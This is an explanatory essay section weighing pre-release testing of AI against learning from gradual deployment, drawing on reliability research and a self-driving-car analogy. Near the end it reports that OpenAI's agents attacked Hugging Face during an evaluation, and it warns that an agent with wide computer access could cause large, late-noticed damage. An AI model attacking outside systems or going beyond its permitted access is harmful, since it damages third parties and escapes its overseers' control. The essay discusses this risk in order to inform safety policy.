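### Whether to test first or learn from use

GPT-6.1 Astra was probably one of the most capable models in the world, but its developer could not show that it was reliable enough to release. Better tests might have shown where people could use it safely.

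People disagree about how much evidence should come before release. Littlewood and Strigini think developers should admit when they cannot demonstrate the required reliability, so that society can refuse the system or openly accept a higher risk at first. A stricter public statement in October 2025, signed by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many others, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive work) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

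OpenAI has long argued that laboratory tests cannot anticipate everything people will do with a model, and that gradual release is therefore an essential source of evidence. Kalra and David Groves made a related argument about cars in a 2017 report. They estimated that allowing self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers would save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect, because human drivers would continue to cause deaths in the meantime.

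Kalra and Groves's argument works best when each failure is limited and easy to see. A car crash harms a few people, and investigators can usually find out what happened. An AI agent with access to many computers could do much more damage in one failure, and people might notice too late. Testing before release is also risky, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Developers of such systems therefore need secure places to test as well as better tests.
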